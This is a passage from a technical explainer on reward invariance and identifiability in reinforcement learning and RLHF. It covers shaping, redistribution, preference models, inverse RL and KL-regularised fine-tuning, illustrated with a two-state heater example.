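*BAMDP Shaping* instead lets the potential depend on what the agent has learned so far. According to Bahrpeyma's summary, a bonus leaves the best learning algorithm for a range of tasks unchanged if and only if it comes from a potential of this kind. Bahrpeyma also reports that, for an agent learning a single task, a bounded potential that only rises during training guarantees that the policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal.

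Bahrpeyma's framework sorts methods by whether they add to the task's reward, replace it, redistribute it over time or relabel its goals, or leave it unchanged and guide the learner in some other way. The invariance theorems apply directly only to additions. Fine-tuning a language model on a reward model counts as replacement, because the learned reward stands in for a goal that nobody has written down as a reward function. The theorems can still show that two reward models are equivalent, but not that either matches the original goal.

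## The full set of changes that keep behaviour the same

When an environment's transition probabilities are known, many more changes are harmless than potential-based shaping alone, because a change only has to preserve behaviour in that environment. The earlier −1000 penalty for an outcome that a reliable heater never produces was one example. Skalse and colleagues worked out every change that preserves the set of optimal policies in a fixed environment, and in 2022 Skalse and Abate did the same for changes that preserve the policy order.

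### Moving reward between the outcomes of an action

Suppose the heater in the two-state room works nine times in ten. Turning it on gives a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, so the expected reward is 0.9. If the reward is instead 0 when the heater works and 9 when it fails, the expected reward is still 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The agent now gets more reward when the heater fails, but it can't make failures more likely, so its best policy stays the same.

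This change is an example of *next-state redistribution*. A reward $R_2$ is a redistribution of $R_1$ if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big],$$

where the next state $s'$ follows the environment's transition probabilities.

Redistribution leaves every Q-value unchanged because the reward enters the Bellman equation only through this expectation. Conversely, two reward functions with the same Q-function must give each action the same expected reward, since that reward equals the action's Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

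The rewards in individual runs do change. In the example, the standard deviation of the immediate reward rises from 0.3 to 2.7, so a learner needs 81 times as many samples to estimate the expected reward as precisely. An agent that accounts for risk as well as average reward might also choose differently.

### Steps that never happen

An *impossible* step has probability zero under the environment's dynamics, so changing its reward does not affect the expectation. Such a change is therefore a special case of redistribution.

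An *unreachable* step, by contrast, could happen if the agent were in the state where the step starts, but the agent never gets there. Suppose the room has a third state, "window open", but no run starts in it and no action leads to it. A reward of 100 for switching the heater off while the window is open affects no run and no policy's expected return. It can still change which action would be best with the window open. As Skalse and colleagues point out, such an edit preserves the courses of action that a policy produces but may not preserve the policy in every state. A designer who might later start the agent with the window open should treat the edit as a real change. The results below assume that every state is reachable.

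### Choosing a new value for every state

Many more changes are possible if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them with a function $\Psi$ that gives a number to each state. $R_2$ is an *optimality-preserving transformation* of $R_1$ if some $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $R_1$.

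A designer can use the definition to construct a reward function. The designer first chooses any value for each state, then sets the reward of each optimal action so that the two sides are equal. The reward of every other action must be low enough that the left side is smaller, by any amount.

We return to the room with a reliable heater, with $\gamma$ = 0.9, and choose $\Psi$ = 3 for cold and $\Psi$ = 20 for comfortable. The table shows one set of rewards that meets the conditions.

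| State and action | Original reward | New reward | New reward plus 0.9 × $\Psi$(next state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, heater on | 1 | −15 | 3 |
| Cold, heater off | 0 | −1 | 1.7 |
| Comfortable, heater on | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Comfortable, heater off | 0 | 17 | 19.7 |

Switching the heater off in a comfortable room now earns 17 at once, compared with 2 for leaving it on. Leaving it on is still better, because returning from cold to comfortable loses 15. The optimal policy is "always on", as under the original reward.

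The recipe always works. At least one action in each state reaches equality, so $\Psi(s)$ is the maximum of the left side over actions. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal value function under $R_2$, and it has only one solution, so $\Psi$ is that value function. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under $R_2$, and by construction they are also the optimal actions under $R_1$.

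The recipe also produces every reward function that has the same optimal actions as the original. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal actions, the conditions hold with $\Psi$ equal to the optimal value function of $R_2$. The set of optimal policies therefore determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. The changes described earlier are special cases. Redistribution keeps $\Psi$ equal to the old optimal values, scaling by $k$ multiplies those values by $k$, and shaping subtracts $\Phi$ from them.

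### Changes that keep the whole policy order

The new rewards in the table do not preserve the policy order. Suppose half of all runs start in the cold state. One policy keeps the room in its starting state, with the heater on if the room is comfortable and off if it is cold. Another policy switches the room between the two states at every step. Both have an expected return of 5 under the original rewards, but under the new rewards the second policy's return rises to 10 while the first's stays at 5.

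Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give the same policy order in a fixed environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. The "if" direction is easy because shaping and positive scaling preserve the order, as shown earlier, and redistribution does not change any policy's expected return.

For the other direction, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a policy's *occupancy measure*. This is a list of how often the policy takes each possible step $(s,a,s')$, with later visits discounted. If the room starts comfortable, the "always on" policy has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for staying comfortable with the heater on, and 0 for everything else. The expected return is the occupancy of each step times its reward, added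 up:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta_\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s').$$

The return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid region, and each reward divides this region into parallel slices, with constant return within each slice. If two rewards rank all policies identically, they produce the same slices in the same order. Since return changes at a constant rate across the slices, the two returns are related by $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ with $a > 0$.

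Scaling $R_1$ by $a$ and then shaping it to add $b$ gives a reward under which every policy has the same return as under $R_2$. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions to show that two rewards that agree on every policy's return can differ only by redistribution and by shaping with a potential that averages zero over the starting states.

The two-state room has eight combinations of state, action and next state, so a reward function for it consists of eight numbers. The occupancy measures span three dimensions, which leaves 8 − 3 = 5 independent ways to change the reward without affecting any policy's return. Redistribution and shaping account for all five. Redistribution provides four, one for each pair of state and action, and shaping provides one, because it has two potentials and one condition on their average.

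A reward function over $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|S|\,|A|\,|S|$ numbers, but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions matter for the policy order after redistribution and unrestricted shaping remove the rest. For example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 reward numbers but only 30 remaining dimensions. Scaling also removes the overall size of the reward in those dimensions.

In the two-state room, two dimensions remain, one for each state. Each measures how much worse it is to leave the heater off for one step in that state. This gap was 1 in both states under the original rewards, but the rewards in the table make it 1.3 in the cold state and 0.3 in the comfortable one. The policy order changed because the ratio of the gaps changed. Multiplying both gaps by the same positive number would have preserved the order.

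An environment with one state and two actions has only one gap. Its sign determines both the optimal action and the policy order, so the two standards coincide. Skalse and Abate prove that in any larger environment, some rewards have the same optimal policies but different policy orders.

### Increasing maps and chance

People sometimes pass a reward through a non-linear function, for example to compress very large values. A strictly increasing function keeps rewards in the same order, so the best option stays the best when an agent makes a single choice and each option has a definite reward. For example, squaring rewards of 0, 5 and 9 gives 0, 25 and 81, and the third option is still the best.

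The best option can change once outcomes are random. Compare two lotteries:

| Lottery | Expected reward | Expected squared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 | 25 |
| 9 or 0 with equal probability | 4.5 | 40.5 |

An agent that maximises the original reward takes the certain 5. Squaring the rewards makes it take the gamble between 0 and 9 instead. Squaring keeps the three outcomes in the same order but widens the gap between 5 and 9 more than the gap between 0 and 5.

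The same thing can happen with any increasing function whose graph is not a straight line over the rewards in question. Some middle reward then maps to a point above or below the line between the points for a lower and a higher reward. With suitable odds, a gamble between the lower and the higher reward is slightly worse than the middle reward before the change and better after it, or the reverse. Whether this changes the optimal policy depends on which gambles the environment offers.

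Even without randomness, a non-linear map of each step's reward can change the optimal policy. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent can earn either 5 on each of two steps or 9 on one step and 0 on the other. The first option has the higher total, 10 against 9. Squaring each step's reward changes the totals to 50 and 81, so the second option becomes better. Such a map is therefore safe in general only if there is one step and no randomness. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues conclude that knowing only the order of outcomes is not always enough to find an optimal policy.

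### When the dynamics change

Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that is harmless in one environment may not be harmless in another. Skalse and colleagues prove a *transfer theorem* about how large the difference can be. For any reward, any two environments with different dynamics, and any choice of a number for each state-action pair, there is a redistribution of the reward that is harmless in the first environment but makes the expected rewards in the second equal the chosen numbers. This holds for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments.

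Suppose the heater works 90% of the time in training and 80% of the time in use. We want a reward that still has an expected value of 0.9 in training but has an expected value of −5 in use. If $x$ is the reward when the heater works and $y$ the reward when it fails, the conditions are

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2y = -5.$$

The solution is $x$ = 6.8 and $y$ = −52.2. In training, an agent with this reward behaves exactly as it would with the original, but in use it leaves the heater off. The general proof repeats this calculation for each state and action. The two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

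The theorem matters when people learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulation, and use it in another. If the training data determine the reward only up to redistribution, no amount of data can rule out the reward with 6.8 and −52.2. The learner's inductive bias then determines which of the equivalent rewards it learns.

The more similar the two environments are, the more extreme the rewards must be. If the heater works 89% of the time in use instead of 80%, an expected reward of −5 requires rewards of 59.9 and −530.1. If all rewards lay between 0 and 1, a change of one percentage point in the heater's reliability could change the expected reward of turning it on by at most 0.01. A learner that keeps its rewards small is therefore probably much safer than the theorem suggests, at least when the dynamics are nearly the same.

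In a later paper, Skalse and Abate show that nearly identical dynamics do not guarantee similar policy orders when rewards are unrestricted, though they had written in 2022 that the orders would presumably be similar. Every class of rewards that are equivalent up to redistribution in the training environment contains rewards that are as far apart as possible in the second environment, measured by a distance based on their policy orders. This holds however small the difference in dynamics is, even if it affects only one state.

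When the dynamics differ more, behaviour can reverse without extreme reward values. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The second environment is the same grid without slipping. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both have an expected reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. Without slipping, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

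A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem, because shaping depends on $\gamma$. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go from a starting state to a final state either directly or through a middle state. Giving the middle state a potential of 100 with $\gamma$ = 0.9 adds 90 to the reward for going there and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving. The subtraction comes one step later, so at $\gamma$ = 0.9 it is discounted to 90 and the two cancel, but at $\gamma$ = 0.95 it is discounted only to 95 and the detour becomes worse by 5. Changing only the distribution of starting states is harmless, because none of the three kinds of change that preserve the policy order depends on where runs begin.

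Two rewards can give the same policy order under all possible dynamics even if they differ by more than shaping and positive scaling. Skalse and Abate give an example, which also works in the two-state room. Let every reward be zero except for turning on the heater in a cold room. One reward function gives 1 if the heater works and 0.5 if it fails, and the other gives 0.5 if it works and 1 if it fails. However reliable the heater is, the expected reward for trying it is positive under both functions, and everything else earns zero. The expected rewards therefore differ only by a positive factor that depends on the environment. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, which covers additions that must be safe for every starting reward.

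### Rewards that ignore the next state

The transfer theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Many designers instead use rewards $R(s,a)$ that depend only on the current state and action. Redistribution is then impossible because each state-action pair has a single reward whatever the next state, so the Q-function determines the reward uniquely.

Shaping survives in a different form. The usual term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ generally depends on the next state, but a designer can replace it with its expectation:

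$$R_2(s,a) = R_1(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

This amounts to shaping followed by a redistribution that averages over next states. Skalse and Abate note that the combination can produce a reward of the simpler type even when neither step does so alone. In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so the averaging has no effect and any potential can be used.

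Expected shaping still depends on the dynamics, so simpler rewards do not entirely remove the transfer problem. Suppose turning on the heater earns a reward of 0.9 and leaving it off earns 0, whatever happens next. The designer applies expected shaping for a heater that works 90% of the time, with a potential of −100 for comfortable and 0 for cold. If the heater then works only 80% of the time, the shaping term for turning it on is too low by 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.8) × 100 = 9. This outweighs the reward of 0.9, so the agent leaves the heater off. The designer still cannot produce arbitrary expected rewards this way, because expected shaping has only one free number per state, while redistribution has free numbers for every action.

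### How much each object tolerates

The table uses these results to order the objects that people compute from a reward. Each object stays the same under more changes to the reward than the one above it.

| Object, in a fixed environment | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The reward function itself | None |
| The Q-function | Next-state redistribution |
| The expected return of every policy | Redistribution, and shaping with a potential that averages zero over starting states |
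| The soft-optimal policy, for a fixed entropy weight | Redistribution and any shaping |
| The policy order | Redistribution, any shaping and positive scaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

The soft-optimal policy's action probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in the same state. Shaping preserves these differences and so leaves the policy unchanged, but scaling changes them and therefore the policy.

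Each object determines the ones below it, so a change that preserves one row also preserves every later row. A designer can use this to check whether a learned reward is good enough for a purpose. If the data determine the reward precisely enough for one row, the learned reward is also good enough for every row below it, as long as the environment stays the same.

Some pairs of objects don't fit into a single ordering. Skalse and colleagues compare one such pair, the Q-function and the exact returns of individual runs. Redistribution preserves the Q-function but can change the return of a run, as it did for the heater that fails one time in ten. Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state preserves the return of every complete run but changes Q-values in later states. The Q-function and the returns therefore each contain information about the reward that the other lacks, so knowing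 both narrows down the reward further than knowing either one.

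## What comparisons and demonstrations can reveal about a reward

Two different rewards may produce the same data in the same proportions. No learner can then tell them apart, even with unlimited data from people and exact knowledge of how the data depend on the reward. A reward is *identifiable* from a kind of data if no other reward would produce the same data, and *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a group. The changes that turn one member of the group into another are invariances of the data, just as the earlier changes were invariances of a policy.

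### Comparing responses to one prompt

Most reward models for language models learn from pairs of responses, with a label for the one a person preferred. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of the choice therefore equal the difference in reward. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, people prefer C to B with probability 0.73 and C to A with probability 0.88.

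If we add 100 to all three rewards, both probabilities stay the same because the differences do. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine the *prompt offset*, a number added to the rewards of all responses to that prompt. The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so we cannot tell which response is better from a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

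Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the difference between the prompts' offsets, if people can make such comparisons consistently. Comparisons are commonly restricted to responses to the same prompt, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no inherent advantage in this restriction.

Comparisons fix the scale of the rewards only relative to the noise in people's choices. Doubling the rewards raises the probability that C beats B from 0.73 to 0.88 if the noise stays the same. But if the log-odds are $\beta$ times the difference in reward, where a lower $\beta$ means noisier choices, then also halving $\beta$ returns the probability to 0.73. The Bradley–Terry model sets $\beta$ to 1 by convention.

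### When the assumed noise is wrong

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from one set of assumptions. Each response has a true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher sum. If the biases are independent draws from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If the differences between biases are Gaussian, the probability that the annotator picks the first response is $\Phi(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The function that converts a difference in reward into a probability is called the *link function*.

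Assuming the wrong link function distorts the estimated gaps between rewards, which can change which policy looks better. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward is 1 higher for B than for A and 5 higher for C than for B. A learner that assumes a Gaussian link would infer gaps of 0.62 and 2.47 from the same choice probabilities, making the second gap about four times the first instead of five. Under the true rewards, a policy that answers C 18% of the time and A otherwise is better than one that always answers B, but under the learned rewards it is worse. The learned rewards still rank the three responses correctly because both link functions are increasing.

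Differences between annotators cause a similar problem. If A, B and C again have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but half the annotators answer at random, C beats B 62% of the time and A 69% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that C's reward is 0.47 higher than B's and 0.80 higher than A's. B's reward also comes out 0.47 higher than A's, so the gap between C and A should be 0.94, not 0.80, and no set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

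Xing (2026) turns this into a general test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. There is a reward that fits the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, fail the test by more than sampling noise can explain.

Xing's explanation is that some differences are harder to notice than others. In one of the paper's examples, relabelled to match ours, people easily see that B is better than A, with log-odds of 0.5, but barely notice that C is better than either, with log-odds of 0.1 each. Most people choose the better option in every pair. But if the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of about 0, 0.33 and 0.27, which wrongly ranks B above C. More data of the same kind would not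 correct this ranking.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that in such cases the fit finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The choice of pairs therefore affects the learned ranking. If nobody compared C with A in Xing's example, the fit would be exact, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and C would rank highest.

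Learning the noise along with the reward does not by itself solve the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own noise level and proves that comparisons then determine neither the level of the rewards nor the joint scale of rewards and noise. Two more probabilities for each response, which the paper calls anchors, are enough to determine both. The ambiguity is worse if each pair of responses has its own noise level. Xing shows that any rewards that score the majority's choice higher in every pair can then fit the data perfectly. A 50–50 split might mean that two responses are equally good or that people cannot see the difference.

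### Which responses the comparisons connect

The comparisons must also link the responses. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, a different constant can be added to each pair's rewards without changing the predicted choices. When the exact choice probabilities are known, a chain of comparisons between every two responses is enough. For a finite number of labels, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the stricter classical requirement that the graph of comparisons be strongly connected, which means that no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. If C won every comparison, its best-fitting reward would be infinite.

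Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million Chatbot Arena comparisons among 130 models, which is easily enough to score each model. In reward modelling, however, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so most pairs of responses are never compared directly. A neural network fills the gaps by giving similar scores to responses with similar features. Its scores for responses unlike any in the training data depend on how it generalizes.

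### Comparing courses of action

In tasks with many steps, people compare *trajectories*, which are complete courses of action, or shorter fragments of them. The usual model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the discounted return of each trajectory or fragment. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited comparisons of each kind cannot determine about the reward when the learner knows the noise level and the discount factor.

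| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any increasing map that keeps zero at zero |
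| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the next row |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Positive scaling, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because fragments can differ in length. If a person compared a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, the log-odds of preferring the step would equal its reward. In the two-state room, warming up a cold room has a reward of 1 and would be preferred to the empty fragment 73% of the time. In the shaping example, the same step has a reward of 5.5 and would be preferred 99.6% of the time. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect that kind of shaping if every trajectory starts in the same state, because the shaping lowers every return by the same amount.

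Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the error rate depends on how far apart the rewards of the two outcomes are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better on average, and if it is worth 9, the safe action is better. A person who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss in both cases, so the answers never show which action is better.

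With Bradley–Terry noise, the person mistakenly prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. These two values can be distinguished with unlimited data but not with a realistic dataset. A person whose choices are ten times noisier ($\beta$ = 0.1) would prefer the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9, and a few thousand labels can detect that difference. With too much noise, the difference again becomes hard to detect.

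Noise in comparisons helps only if the learner knows its form. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact noise model, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of gaps. Asking about lotteries avoids this dependence. If a person says without error whether the risky action is better than the safe one, the learner knows whether the win is worth more or less than 10. With unlimited answers of this kind, the learner can work out the order of all policies in the same environment.

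### Learning from demonstrations

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches a demonstrator act in an environment and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. What the learner can recover about the reward depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions.

An optimal demonstrator's choices show only which actions are best, so they cannot rule out any optimality-preserving transformation of the reward, even if the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time. They constrain the reward even less in states the demonstrator never visits, where it can be almost anything as long as going there does not become worthwhile.

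A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to $\beta$ times its optimal Q-value. An entropy-regularised demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy, which also accounts for its own future randomness. Both choose much worse actions less often than slightly worse ones, so their behaviour reveals how far apart the actions are in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known $\beta$, either kind of demonstrator determines the reward up to next-state redistribution and potential-based shaping. This is enough to determine how the reward ranks policies in the same environment.

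Trajectory comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations if the dynamics may change later. They rule out redistributing reward among possible outcomes, because people judge the outcome that occurred. Demonstrations reveal only what the demonstrator expected on average, so the transfer theorem applies to them in full.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that explains an entropy-regularised demonstrator. They use rewards that depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. For any function $v$ that gives a number to each state, the reward

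$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

produces the observed policy $\pi$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy. The function $v$ is then the demonstrator's value function, and the policy says nothing about it. The reward therefore has one free number for each state, just as potential-based shaping does.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor or different dynamics can remove most of this freedom. In the two-state room, a soft-optimal demonstrator with an entropy weight of 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9 turns the heater on 73% of the time under both the original reward and the version shaped with a potential of 5 for comfortable and 0 for cold. A demonstrator with $\gamma$ = 0.5 still turns it on 73% of the time under the original reward, but 95% of the time under the shaped one, because the shaping terms no longer cancel.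 Someone who observes both demonstrators can therefore tell the two rewards apart.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. The true reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. A known deadline can also replace the second environment, because the demonstrator's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. This again determines the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the actions have varied enough effects.

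In practice, the two environments must differ by more than the theorem requires. Suppose both demonstrators have $\gamma$ = 0.9, but the heater works every time in one room and 99% of the time in the other. The second demonstrator turns it on 73.1% of the time under the original reward and 74.0% under the shaped one. Small errors in estimating these frequencies would cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations must be well conditioned for the solution to be stable.

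### Preferences that follow regret

The results for comparisons assume that people judge a fragment by its *partial return*, the total reward collected within it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. Suppose each step in a grid earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and two fragments start from the same square, one moving two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, though most would presumably prefer the first.

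Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge a fragment by the regret of its actions compared with acting optimally. The fragment that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has 4, so with Bradley–Terry noise people would choose the first 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted those preferences better than partial return did, and learning with it led to better policies.

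They also prove that preferences based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies, even without noise and with an unknown discount factor. Preferences based on partial return may not, for example if the agent can end the task and the fragments in each pair have equal length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step then cancels out of every comparison but can change the optimal policy. In the grid, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 would leave all the preferences unchanged but make the agent avoid the goal. Skalse and colleagues' stronger result for fragments does not conflict with this, because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

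If people follow regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner takes one quantity for another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it then learns the *optimal advantage function*,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. In the two-state room it is 0 for turning the heater on and −1 for leaving it off. Shaping with the optimal values as the potential gave exactly this reward earlier, so an agent trained on it has the same optimal policies.

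The mistake is harmless as long as the highest learned value in every state is zero. But comparisons of equal-length fragments do not determine what constant is added to all the learned values. In the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the learner adds 1.5 to both, going forward and back earns 1, so the agent can collect reward forever by never reaching the goal. A constant that makes the total reward of every loop negative gives the agent a reason to end the task, even if it should carry on.

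Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by including fragments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps. This produced much better policies in 30 small grid worlds, though it did not bring the highest value in every state exactly to zero. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem, since adding the same constant to every action's advantage does not change which is highest.

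For a language model that gives a single response, reading the learned score as a reward or as an advantage makes no difference beyond an offset that depends only on the prompt. The rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −2, −1 and 0, and comparisons cannot distinguish these from the original rewards. The interpretation matters more in longer conversations, where developers have often trained on each turn separately, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This ignores a response's effects on later turns if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes them.

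Another approach is to bring people's judgements closer to the model the learner assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed annotators either the partial return or the regret of each fragment, and their choices then followed that quantity more closely. Training people to judge by one of these quantities also worked when they labelled the task they had trained on. When they labelled a new task, the training for partial return still worked but the training for regret did not, possibly because calculating regret had tired them out.

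### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Learning algorithms usually return one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the output that does best in the worst case across all the rewards that fit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a person has said only that C is at least as good as A, and the task is to estimate by how much. The true difference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the robust estimate is 0.5, with a largest possible error of 0.5. This worst-case error measures how uninformative the data are for the task. If we also knew that people choose C over A 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would give a difference of 0.41 and the error would fall to zero.

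When the task is to output a reward, the robust choice may not fit the data. If only two rewards fit, the one halfway between them has the smallest worst-case distance from the truth, even though it is certainly wrong. The method also depends on having the right set of candidates, and a wrong noise model would make that set wrong.

Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer what people value from their choices over time, and they often resolve it with a *normalisation*, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero in every state. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise this to fixing the average reward under a reference policy. They also show that comparing the values of policies in the same environment needs no normalisation, because the logarithm of the demonstrator's action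 probabilities can stand in for the reward. In the two-state room, these logarithms are −0.31 for turning the heater on and −1.31 for leaving it off. Using them as rewards, "always on" beats "always off" by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as under the true reward.

If the dynamics change, the choice of normalisation can affect which policy is optimal under the recovered reward. Assigning zero reward to leaving the heater off recovers the true reward in this room only because that action earns nothing, which the demonstrations could not have confirmed.

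Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses needs only to rank them correctly, so any increasing function of the true reward will do. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win its comparison can supply such a score without the Bradley–Terry model. But such a score could change the order of policies while keeping C on top, as the earlier edit did by raising B from 1 to 1.9.

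## Which changes survive KL-regularised fine-tuning

Scoring C highest is enough for picking the best of several responses, but not for fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The trained policy keeps some probability on A and B, and every reward affects how much. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta$ = 1, the best policy under the penalty gives C most often. Raising B's reward to 1.9 makes B the most common response, even though C still has the highest reward.

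### The optimum in closed form

The objective is an average over prompts. If the policy is free to behave differently on each prompt, we can solve for one prompt at a time and drop $x$ from the notation. The task is then to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into

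$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator gives each response a weight, its reference probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. These weights usually don't sum to 1, so we divide them by their sum $Z$ to get a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

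Replacing the denominator by $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ splits the objective into two parts:

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second part is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum this way, but the formula is older. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

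In the three-response example, the weights are 0.5 for A, 0.3 × $e$ = 0.815 for B and 0.2 × $e^2$ = 1.478 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.793, gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

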